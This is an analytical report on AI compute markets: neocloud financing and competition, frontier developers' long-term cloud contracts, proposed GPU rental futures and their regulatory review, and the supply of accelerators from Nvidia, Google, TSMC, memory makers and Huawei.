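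Restrictions on building make existing sites more valuable. This favours the hyperscalers, which have the most sites, but it also favours outsiders that already have a large grid connection. CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency miner, and miners need much the same power supply as AI companies. A newcomer without a grid connection may wait years for one.

The compute shortage has made the AI cloud market look easier to enter than it is. While the big clouds have no capacity to spare, a neocloud can rent out all its machines without being cheaper or better than they are. When the shortage ends, it will have to compete with them on price or quality.

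The next barrier is money. Suppose a provider spends $50,000 on an accelerator, including its share of the building and network, borrows the whole sum, and runs the chip nonstop. The table shows the hourly rent that would cover the loan, excluding electricity and staff. The figures are invented but plausible.

| Interest rate | Loan repaid over 4 years | Loan repaid over 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.61 | $1.12 |
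| 12% | $1.88 | $1.39 |

A hyperscaler that borrows at 5% has a cost advantage of 27 cents an hour over a neocloud that borrows at 12%. The useful life of the chip matters more. A lender who expects the chip to be nearly worthless after four years will want the money back by then, which adds 49 cents an hour at either interest rate. Chipmakers release better products every year or two, so nobody knows how long a chip will stay useful. A neocloud with one kind of asset and a few customers has to accept its lender's guess, while a hyperscaler can move old chips to less demanding work inside its own business.

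Credit became a bigger worry in the autumn of 2026, when shares tied to AI fell sharply. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists financing and doubtful returns on AI spending among investors' concerns. Neoclouds also depend on Nvidia, which has helped finance some of its own customers. Tunguz reports that Nvidia tightened its financing terms as the neoclouds' and laboratories' share of its sales dipped from 45.3% to 44.1%. One quarter's dip proves little, but tighter financing from Nvidia could put pressure on neoclouds.

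A price war could be severe. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Epoch AI puts a data centre's total power at roughly twice that of its chips. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each chip costs about 11 cents an hour. A provider that already owns the chip will keep renting it out as long as the price covers electricity and a little for staff, even if it needs $1.39 an hour to repay its lender. So falling prices would bankrupt providers long before they forced chips off the market. The chips would pass to new owners, most likely bigger companies with cheaper credit. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that "there will be consolidation".

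### What long contracts do to the market

The largest customers reserve their compute years ahead. Anthropic's amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. For comparison, businesses worldwide spent about $500 billion on cloud infrastructure in the year to June 2026, by Synergy Research Group's estimate.

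Other totals for Anthropic are smaller because they count fewer things. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. That leaves roughly $85 billion for other providers, including the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts only what Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity, which is at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity.

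Joskow lists long contracts among the ways that incumbents shut out rivals, and Anthropic's could have that effect. When Amazon fills a data centre with Anthropic's work, no one else can use that data centre or the memory chips and grid connections that went into it, so a smaller provider that wants the same inputs has to wait.

But most of the capacity in these contracts doesn't exist yet, and the contracts will get it built. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring in. A provider with a signed customer can borrow against the contract. Baumol and Lee thought a price cut could not deter this kind of entry, and the agreements with Nscale and Lambda suggest that it happens. A large developer has good reason to sponsor new suppliers, since it doesn't want to depend on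 two or three.

So competition for the largest customers takes place before the data centres are built, and it mostly stops once the contract is signed. Anthropic can't easily leave Google for a cheaper supplier in 2028 if it must pay Google anyway. It can still add suppliers, and Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it intends to set up its own data centres. A screening rule that covers only companies renting out compute would miss those.

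The contracts also carry a risk for the companies renting out the compute. Kahn points out that Anthropic's own customers mostly pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice. Amodei says Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the tenth percentile, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. If that margin proved too small, some very large clusters would come onto the rental market at once, and smaller developers and unexpected buyers could then afford them.

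### How hard it is to switch

The best official evidence on switching comes from the UK Competition and Markets Authority, which finished a nearly two-year market investigation into cloud services in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each held 30 to 40% of British spending on IaaS, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. It blamed the low switching rate on technical differences between clouds, the fees that providers charge for moving data out, and Microsoft's terms for running its software on rivals' machines.

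Customers may rarely switch because they are satisfied rather than stuck, so the case for lock-in rests on the obstacles that the authority identified. Those obstacles apply unevenly to AI. Most of the customers the authority studied keep databases and office systems in the cloud, tied together with one provider's tools. An AI job is often more portable because it consists of code, training data and a saved copy of the model, and most neoclouds run the same Nvidia chips and software as the hyperscalers.

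Data transfer fees matter much more to some cloud customers than to others. At an illustrative five cents a gigabyte, moving two terabytes costs $100, a minor expense for a university group. Moving ten petabytes, the size of a huge training dataset, costs $500,000. A hospital with ten petabytes of scans and a small computing budget would hesitate to pay that. Anthropic pays SpaceX that much in rent about every eighteen minutes.

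For frontier developers, the bigger obstacles to switching providers are software tuned to one make of chip and the lack of spare capacity elsewhere. SpaceX can end Anthropic's Colossus lease in 90 days, but Anthropic could need much longer to replace the lease's capacity of around 300,000 H100-equivalents.

### Small rentals and whole data centres

The market for small, short rentals is close to contestable. A firm can enter with a few hundred accelerators in rented data center space and sell them if the business fails. Customers have little to move and can try a new provider for an afternoon. Reliability varies, and hyperscalers can bundle accelerators with the other services a company uses. Even so, a provider that overcharged for eight GPUs, or turned away a customer who needed only eight, would lose the sale to one of many others.

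Very large connected clusters are a different market. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, Colossus 1 would need about 420 megawatts if it consisted entirely of H100s. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had 850 megawatts of active capacity in total at the end of 2025. Colossus actually needs less because newer chips do more work per watt, but a cluster on that scale is still beyond nearly all of the 200 neoclouds. An entrant would have to sink billions of dollars into a site, a network and a power supply that suit only a handful of customers. Firms enter this market because a developer has already promised to pay, not to take advantage of temporarily high prices.

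Customers who want a few thousand accelerators for some months fall between the two. The larger neoclouds compete hard for their business, and failures or a credit squeeze would reduce the choice of supplier most for these customers.

The boundary between these segments also moves. In 2023, a cluster of 20,000 H100s was big enough for Amazon to announce. Such a cluster needs about 28 megawatts, and CoreWeave had enough capacity at the end of 2025 to run around thirty of them. A training run of fixed size therefore moves over time from the part of the market with few suppliers to the part with many. A regulator concerned only with the world's largest run can expect to deal with few providers for some time, but not if they also want to cover everyone able to repeat the largest run of three years ago.

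## Is computing power becoming a standard commodity with a public price?

Small rentals of AI chips have many sellers, and customers can change provider in an afternoon. Financial exchanges now want to trade chip time as a commodity, like oil. In May 2026 CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced contracts on the rental price of Nvidia's chips. If these contracts succeed, part of the compute market will have a published price.

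### Four tests

Wheat is a commodity because it comes in standard grades, buyers don't care which farm grew it, it sells for roughly one price after adjusting for transport, and anyone who buys too much can easily resell the rest. Rented compute meets some of these conditions better than others.

Computing power now has something like grades, since an H100 is the same chip whichever company owns it. That is a change from 2014, when the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse backed a marketplace for spare cloud capacity. Randolf Roth, the marketplace's chief executive, says in The Economist's *How to turn compute into a financial asset* (2026) that it never grew large because general-purpose processors were too hard to standardise and connecting different clouds cost too much. Nvidia's dominance has since made the hardware much more standardised.

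Sellers are only partly interchangeable, because some neoclouds keep their machines running much better than others. Compute least resembles a standard commodity in its pricing. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges, gave its preliminary understanding that private two-party deals account for most of the market's value and that prices differ widely between providers, regions and types of contract. Two customers can pay very different amounts for the same chip without either of them knowing.

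Customers do resell computing power, but informally. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described customers dividing up their rented clusters and subletting the parts. Ty Greenberg, a co-founder of the compliance company Caffrey.AI, argues in Kutler (2026), *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*, that compute still has no deep and transparent secondary market. The CFTC similarly took the provisional view that compute may not yet be interchangeable, standardised or liquid enough to behave like other commodities with futures.

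### One chip for one month

A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract for the H100 chip and one for its successor, the B200. Each contract represents 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running nonstop for an average month (365 × 24 ÷ 12). A one-cent change in the hourly price changes a contract's value by $7.30. Traders can buy or sell contracts for any of the next 36 months. The contracts settle in cash, not computing time, against a rental index from Silicon Data, a company that collects GPU prices.

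Suppose the H100 contract for next March trades at $2.80 an hour. A developer that will need one H100 all month buys a contract, and a neocloud with one H100 to rent out sells one. The table assumes that both also rent at that month's index price.

| Index at settlement | Month's rent | Payment on the contract | Developer's net cost | Neocloud's net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.30 | $1,679 | Developer pays $365 | $2,044 | $2,044 |
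| $2.80 | $2,044 | None | $2,044 | $2,044 |
| $3.30 | $2,409 | Neocloud pays $365 | $2,044 | $2,044 |

Each side gives up the chance of a better price in return for knowing the price in advance. Trading and settlement fees for a non-member are $6.85 a contract, or less than a cent an hour. A lender who can see the neocloud's income for the next year may also charge it less interest or accept a longer loan. In the invented loan example from the previous section, a neocloud borrowing at 12% over four years needed $1.88 an hour. It could lock in a price above that for as many months as buyers would pay it, though they would probably offer less for later months as the chip aged.

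Real hedges would be less precise, because few companies pay exactly the index price. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the best hedge removes a fraction ρ² of the variance in a company's costs. Here ρ is the correlation between changes in the company's own price and changes in the futures price. At a correlation of 0.85, the hedge removes about 72% of the variance but reduces the standard deviation, or typical swing, by only 47%. At a correlation of 0.5, hedging is hardly worth the trouble because it reduces the standard deviation by only 13%.

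Xing also simulates futures on AI tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and finds that they would cut the swings in a company's costs by 62% to 78%. Those figures are closer to a best case than a forecast because the simulation assumes how prices move instead of using trading records.

### The regulator's review

CME published the terms of its compute futures on 11 August 2026 and planned to start trading them on 5 October, subject to review. The CFTC issued its request for comment on 19 August. Its questions included whether a provider could manipulate a contract by changing its posted prices, and whether an exchange should list a contract that depends on data the regulator can't check. Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, objected to the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards'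 on compute futures*).

The contracts missed their date after Campbell reported, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, that CME would not have approval by early October. The CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" and its own consultation, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). That consultation closed on 20 October and drew more than 100 responses, Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. The CFTC appears not to have announced a decision by early December.

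Several competitors are waiting too. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans contracts on an index from Ornn, another GPU price publisher, and on one from NATIVX. Nodal Exchange (2026), which specialises in electricity futures, announced contracts on an index from Compute Desk. Intercontinental's Ornn contract would settle on the average of daily prices, according to daily.dev's *ICE plans GPU compute futures with Ornn index partner*. An average suits a customer who uses a chip all month better than a single day's price would.

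Computing power could become a commodity even with four price indices, since oil has more than one benchmark. But the indices have to move together, and nobody has yet had to use them to settle large sums.

### A price for the fringe

Both CME contracts track "neocloud indices (non-hyperscaler)" for on-demand rentals, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. On-demand customers pay by the hour without a long commitment. The indices exclude the hyperscalers, which own most AI compute, and the multi-year contracts through which frontier developers get their capacity.

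Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, presents this as a strength, because the index doesn't depend on the prices of a few very large companies. He has an interest in the outcome. Kutler reports that DRW and CME's venture arm have both invested in Silicon Data, and that some of the price data comes from Compute Exchange, a marketplace Wilson co-founded. None of this shows that the index is wrong, but someone holding 10,000 contracts would gain $73,000 for every cent it rose, and could try to push it up by overpaying for a modest number of chips.

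A regulator could use such an index to spot a sudden jump in rents, which might mean that a large buyer is collecting capacity from many small providers, a pattern no single provider would notice. The jump might equally mean that a popular new application has launched, and the index wouldn't identify the buyer in either case.

Cash-settled futures also don't give anyone new access to compute, because they pay out money rather than GPU time. Physical settlement would, and the trading company Architect and Compute Desk have announced a network through which futures traders could exchange their positions for GPU capacity, according to Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*. A provider might then receive customers from an exchange, much as it already receives unknown users when a customer sublets, and someone would have to check who they were.

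### Rents since 2023

The indices are too new to give a consistent price series from 2023. Silicon Data said in August 2026 that it had spent two years building its price history, which puts the start around mid-2024. The clearest figure for 2023 is the purchase price of an H100, which Xing reports rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 during that year's shortage. Rents later fell, but had recovered by spring 2026, when SemiAnalysis launched an index of one-year H100 contracts. Half the providers it asked had no block of even 64 H100s or H200s to rent.

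Ornn's H100 price reached a record of $2.94 an hour on 25 May 2026 and then fell by 3% to 9%, to between $2.68 and $2.85, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. Spot rents for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, had risen 48% between February and April. Public reports don't make clear how the H100 price moved through the autumn, even though it is supposed to be easy to look up.

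The recovery shows that old chips don't always lose value steadily. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and four years later its rental price was rising because customers couldn't get enough newer chips.

### Hours that nobody can store

If traders expect wheat to cost more next month, they buy some now and store it, which raises today's price and lowers next month's. GPU-hours can't be stored. An hour that a provider fails to rent out is lost, so nothing smooths the price between a glut and a shortage. Electricity has the same problem but has had successful futures markets since the 1990s, a comparison that both Xing and the CFTC draw. The problem may even be a little milder for compute, because a customer can often postpone a training run but can't postpone heating a house.

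Unlike electricity, chips go out of date. Xing puts Nvidia's product cycle at 18 to 24 months, and CME plans to list contracts three years ahead. The last H100 contract in the first batch would cover September 2029, when the chip will be seven years old and perhaps rare in the places whose prices the index uses. An exchange can add a contract for each new chip, as CME has done with the B200, but that splits traders among several thin markets.

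Nvidia's influence is another difficulty. Xing puts its share of the high-end market above 80% and compares its position to that of OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. Buyers of H100 futures would be betting partly on how many newer chips Nvidia decided to ship. Partly for this reason, Xing rejects futures on the chips themselves and prefers contracts on hours of computing, with the H100 as the standard and hours on other chips converted to H100 hours.

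The seller may also go bankrupt before it delivers, so *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved capacity as a mixture of a commodity and a loan. A cash-settled future would compensate a developer for higher rents after its neocloud collapsed, but during a shortage the developer might still find no chips to rent.

### How much computing is in an hour?

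Computing power on different chips is hard to convert into a common unit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, found at least five different definitions of a "standard compute unit" in public use. CME and Silicon Data define it as one H100 working for an hour, with preset conversion rates for other chips. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills by the hour of computing at 312 trillion operations a second, the rated speed of Nvidia's older A100.

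Li and colleagues argue that all such units measure a chip's specified performance, not the performance a customer gets. Chips lose time exchanging data, slow down when they overheat, develop faults and sometimes share their capacity with other users. An operator can also lie about what it has. Two H100s with identical specifications can therefore deliver different amounts of work.

The proposed unit corrects the rated figure for network losses, heat, faults and load, and adds spot checks frequent enough to make cheating unprofitable. In a test on ten servers in Shanghai, the calibrated rating for AMD's MI300X chip differed by 74% from the rating calculated from its datasheet, and for two Chinese chips the gap was about 31%. The calibrated ratings come from the network that would use the unit, and outsiders can't reproduce them from published specifications, so part of the gap may come from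 the calibration and not the chips.

Even identical Nvidia chips in one machine can fall short of ideal scaling. On a server with eight H100s, a routine operation in which the chips pool their results reached 87% to 93% of the ideal, depending on how much data they exchanged.

### Tens of thousands of connected chips

Those losses matter more as a cluster grows, so large clusters have no obvious standard grade. A cluster of 50,000 H100s on a slow network is a different product from one on a fast network, and a neocloud couldn't fill an order for either with chips spread across five cities. Because large clusters differ in these ways, buyers and sellers negotiate each deal.

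There is a little resale, such as Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, whose price became public only through a share prospectus. If the fee of $1.25 billion a month covered only that site's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, it would come to about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, nearly twice Ornn's record. The fee also covers part of a second site, so the true rate is lower, and whether Anthropic pays more or less than the public price can't be determined from the fee alone.

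Futures would be a poor hedge for a customer of this size. Hedging 300,000 chips for one month would take 300,000 contracts, worth about $610 million at $2.80 per chip-hour. The payout would depend on the hourly rates much smaller customers pay neoclouds for chips, and a buyer that large might move the index just by trying to rent chips. Exchanges usually limit how many contracts one trader can hold, and the CFTC has asked how to set those limits for compute. Under a sensible limit, a frontier developer could probably hedge only a small part of its needs.

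## Is the market for AI chips opening up?

Compute can have a public price only because so many providers rent out the same few Nvidia chips. If other designers took more of the market, buyers would have more choice, but an hour of compute from one provider would be harder to compare with an hour from another. Other designers have begun to gain share, mainly because Google now sells its TPUs to other companies. But Google, Nvidia and most of their rivals still depend on the same few manufacturers.

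### How far Nvidia's share has fallen

Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of all AI compute sold since 2022 at 100% in early 2022 and 65% at the end of 2025. Google had 18% by then, followed by AMD, Amazon and Huawei. The 100% is too high because Epoch AI tracks Google's TPUs only from 2023, although Google has used them in its own data centres since 2015, and its coverage of other chips before 2023 is also weaker. Nvidia has therefore lost less share than the two figures suggest.

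Cumulative share changes slowly, so quarterly sales show a shift sooner. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures for the last quarter of 2025.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia's share of new shipments was almost the same as its share of the cumulative total, so its share had more or less stopped falling by then. Google was gaining share, but from the smaller designers.

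In 2026 Google gained on Nvidia too. Broadcom turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, and Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that it shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter. The number of chips rose about 65% from the previous quarter, but their total computing capacity doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 6 million chips in 2026. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's recent chips at 2.5 to 3.5 H100-equivalents each, which gives 15 to 21 million H100-equivalents for the year, or four to five million a quarter. Google's output was therefore about a third of Nvidia's at the end of 2025 and between two-fifths and a half in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is rough, and one strong quarter may partly reflect the timing of a new chip.

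Nvidia's lead is larger by revenue. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for August to October 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, while Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment in about the same three months. AMD, which sells to anyone, has made less headway. Prickett Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, judged in August that AMD might not be taking any share of AI systems from Nvidia.

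### What protected Nvidia

For nearly two decades, programmers have written AI software for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA platform. Open research papers still mention Nvidia's chips far more than anyone else's, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Mentions of AMD's chips nearly doubled in a year, to 472, but were still less than half of Apple's 998. Academic papers are a poor guide to what the largest companies use, though, and large companies can leave Nvidia much more easily.

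Suppose a developer needs 50 engineers, costing $25 million a year in total, to adapt its software to a second make of chip and keep it working. That is 0.5% of what a developer with a $5 billion annual compute budget spends on compute. A start-up that spends $5 million could not justify the expense and would have to wait for someone else to do the work. So the biggest customers diversify first, while small customers, who buy in the most commodity-like part of the market, stay with Nvidia.

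Networking also helped Nvidia, which sells the links between chips as well as the chips. In its standard rack, 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed. Networking brings in 15 to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Rival chip designers can now buy much of this networking equipment from other suppliers, such as Broadcom. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company's AI networking revenue more than doubled in a year.

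The third protection is manufacturing capacity that Nvidia reserves in advance. The largest designers take nearly all of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which leaves little for newcomers. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who says that a lack of TPUs has forced even Google to buy Nvidia's GPUs in large quantities.

Nvidia's prices suggest that these protections are strong. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Some of that margin pays for design and software. Suppose a newcomer spent $5 billion developing an equally good chip that also cost $6,400 to make. At a price of $30,000, it would recover that $5 billion after selling about 210,000 chips. But if Nvidia cut its price to $10,000 and the newcomer had to match it, the newcomer would need to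 sell about 1.4 million. A new chip takes years to develop, so Joskow's objection to contestability theory applies even more strongly to chips than to cloud services.

A company that will use the chips itself has an advantage because it doesn't have to find customers. This helps explain why the most successful challengers are hyperscalers. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that all the major hyperscalers now design AI chips. It also gives a forecast that custom chips will account for 27.8% of AI servers shipped in 2026, with shipments growing 44.6% over the year, compared with 16.1% for GPUs sold on the open market.

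### Google becomes a chip seller

For years, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them from Google. ComSoc Techblog's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google now also sells TPU systems to customers for their own data centres and supplies them to a cloud joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak expects the direct sales to grow from 0.3 gigawatts of equipment in the second half of 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. The 2027 figure is nearly four times CoreWeave's active capacity at the end of 2025.

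Three announcements in one week of October 2026 showed the market opening up. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, that Oracle will rent them out from 2027, and that Anthropic's share prospectus ties about $400 billion of spending to them. That total includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, but also $114.5 billion owed to Google Cloud, some of which may pay for other things, and at least $125 billion that Anthropic only estimates it could spend between 2028 and 2031. OpenAI's planned TPU purchase is also small compared with its commitments to Nvidia, which Huang put at roughly $600 billion through 2030.

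Being able to buy TPUs can help a company even if it never uses one. SemiAnalysis argued that customers get some of the gains from TPUs before turning one on, presumably because Nvidia offers better terms to a buyer that could leave. OpenAI's history fits this. It began renting TPUs in 2025, a new deal with Nvidia followed, and OpenAI then said it had no current plans to use TPUs. The market is contestable in this way only for very large customers, since a start-up renting eight GPUs has too little business to bargain with.

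Amazon's chips supplied a smaller share of new AI compute, about 5% at the end of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both use them, and their orders are large enough to justify the engineering. Amazon is still one of Nvidia's biggest customers, partly because its cloud customers still ask for Nvidia's chips.

More competition between chip designers doesn't make the cloud more of a commodity. An hour on a TPU can't replace an hour on an H100 for a customer whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents are only approximate because chips differ in memory and software. The very large customers who can use several kinds of chip gain the most from the competition. Sales of TPUs to outsiders also mean that a regulator trying to find the chips, which once had to ask only Google, would now also have to ask Oracle, Anthropic and neoclouds such as Fluidstack.

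### The factories that rivals share

TSMC makes chips for all five hyperscalers and for Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware. The leading accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use TSMC's 5-nanometre or 3-nanometre processes, where a smaller number means more densely packed transistors. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of this capacity, with a range of 85 to 95%.

TSMC's share of the wider contract chipmaking market, which includes older and simpler chips, has risen to a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026). AI chips now bring in around a third of TSMC's revenue (Prickett Morgan, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, 2026). TSMC makes AI chips for both Google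 and Nvidia, so it keeps the business when Google takes share from Nvidia.

Advanced packaging shows how a shortage can ease while a chokepoint remains. Nearly all high-end accelerators use TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates CoWoS capacity at about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 100,000 at the end of 2026, a sevenfold increase that belongs entirely to TSMC.

The three makers of high-bandwidth memory compete much harder with one another. Samsung's share of revenue rose to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). SK Hynix's share was 50%, down from 58% one quarter earlier, according to *Samsung Expected to Overtake SK Hynix in Third-Quarter HBM Revenue* (Kwon, 2026), a report for the Korean news site inews24. Micron has nearly all the rest. Kwon also cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein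 that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with revenue of $8.7 billion to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. Bernstein based this estimate on regional export statistics, so the ranking is uncertain, but the gap has clearly narrowed.

SK Hynix lost ground because its newest memory took longer than expected to pass a customer's tests. According to the research firm TrendForce, it moved some of the idle capacity to ordinary memory. Memory plants are therefore less of a sunk cost than plants that can make only one product.

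High profits would normally attract newcomers, but they have still not produced a fourth supplier. *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company had an 80% operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 and long-term agreements with 14 major customers. Smaller Taiwanese companies have expanded, but in the older kinds of memory that the big three are leaving behind, according to *Third-Quarter DRAM Revenue Up 24.5%* (Park, 2026), another inews24 report. Nanya's revenue, for example, rose 60% in one quarter.

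Neither TSMC nor a new rival can add leading-edge capacity without ASML, which still has no competitor in EUV lithography.

### How a chipmaker chooses its customers' competitors

While orders exceed supply, Nvidia's delivery schedule helps determine which neoclouds open first. Nvidia can also hold chips back. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025 and probably meant to sell them to Chinese customers once exports were allowed. An H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so the stock had more than twice the computing capacity of Colossus 1.

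Nvidia can also guarantee revenue to a neocloud. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia to buy any capacity CoreWeave doesn't sell to other customers through April 2032. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave.

Such a guarantee is valuable because lenders care about it. In the earlier invented example, if Nvidia's promise let the neocloud borrow at a hyperscaler's interest rate, it would save 27 cents an hour on each accelerator, or about $9,500 over a four-year loan. The promise costs Nvidia nothing as long as demand lasts, but in a glut Nvidia would have to pay for unsold capacity just as its own chip sales were falling.

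Nvidia also supports customers in other ways. Its own cloud service mostly runs on chips that it has sold to other companies and rents back, according to Epoch AI, so Nvidia may be both a cloud provider's supplier and its customer. Parekh reports that in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will contain only Nvidia's chips.

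Nvidia has a good reason to keep neoclouds in business because, unlike the hyperscalers, they can't design their own chips. The number of compute providers therefore depends partly on Nvidia's sales strategy, and some providers that look like independent competitors would struggle without its help. A government could use this dependence, for instance by requiring Nvidia to sell only to providers that screen their customers. But Nvidia's hold on neoclouds will weaken as they become able to buy TPUs.

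### China builds its own supply

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, relies on SMIC rather than TSMC for new production, so the US can't cut it off with export controls on TSMC or Nvidia. Controls on lithography machines still hold Huawei back, because SMIC can't buy the machines that make the densest chips. Somala and Bye expect Chinese substitutes for those machines only after 2030.

Huawei will make an estimated 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Its flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100. Multiplying the gap in chip numbers by the speed gap with the B300 gives Huawei roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's total computing power.

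Huawei is trying to make up for weak chips in several ways. It can put more silicon into each chip, but this causes more defects. It plans to connect 8,192 chips in a single system, though chips that are far apart will exchange data more slowly. It also plans to stack layers of logic, but this won't reach its AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia will reportedly do the same in 2028. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030.

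Satellite images of Huawei's data-centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, support a similar conclusion. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how much power the buildings could use from the number and size of their rooftop cooling units, then worked out which Huawei chips were on sale when each building opened. They estimated that the working buildings have a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000, but even the higher figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

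China's main problem is its supply of chips, rather than power or buildings. Its data centres have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 in the United States, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. China plans a national data centre network in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese by 2028, but James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, doubts that local factories can make enough of them. By March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent in computing capacity to about 690,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped nearly three times that capacity in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

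Reports of bigger Chinese sites need checking against these totals. In July, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips, and had switched on part of it. Cottier and Bye searched widely for large Chinese sites and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They may have missed Z.ai's site, but more probably most of it was not yet running.

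For now, Huawei's chips are also not an alternative for customers outside China. Huawei has put off selling them abroad because Chinese demand exceeds what it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). That could change if its output grew much faster than Somala and Bye expect.

### Which layer will stay narrow

The table applies three tests from the theory of market entry to each layer. The index is the concentration measure used in Akimitsu's comparison, recalculated from newer figures where they exist.

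| Layer | Index | What a failed entrant loses | Speed of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | about 10,000 | Decades of research | Chinese machines after 2030 |
| Leading-edge logic | about 8,100 | Very expensive plants, plus years of learning | Years, even for an experienced chipmaker |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 3,900 | Less, since plants can switch to ordinary memory | Quarters for the existing three, years for anyone else |
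| Chip design | about 4,800 | All design and software costs | Years, but easier for companies that will use the chips |

Chip design has a higher concentration index than memory, but it is the layer most likely to open up further. Its index is high because of Nvidia's large lead, which Google is reducing, and any company that buys hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year has the scale to design its own. Memory could remain a three-firm market for years, with the lead passing between them.

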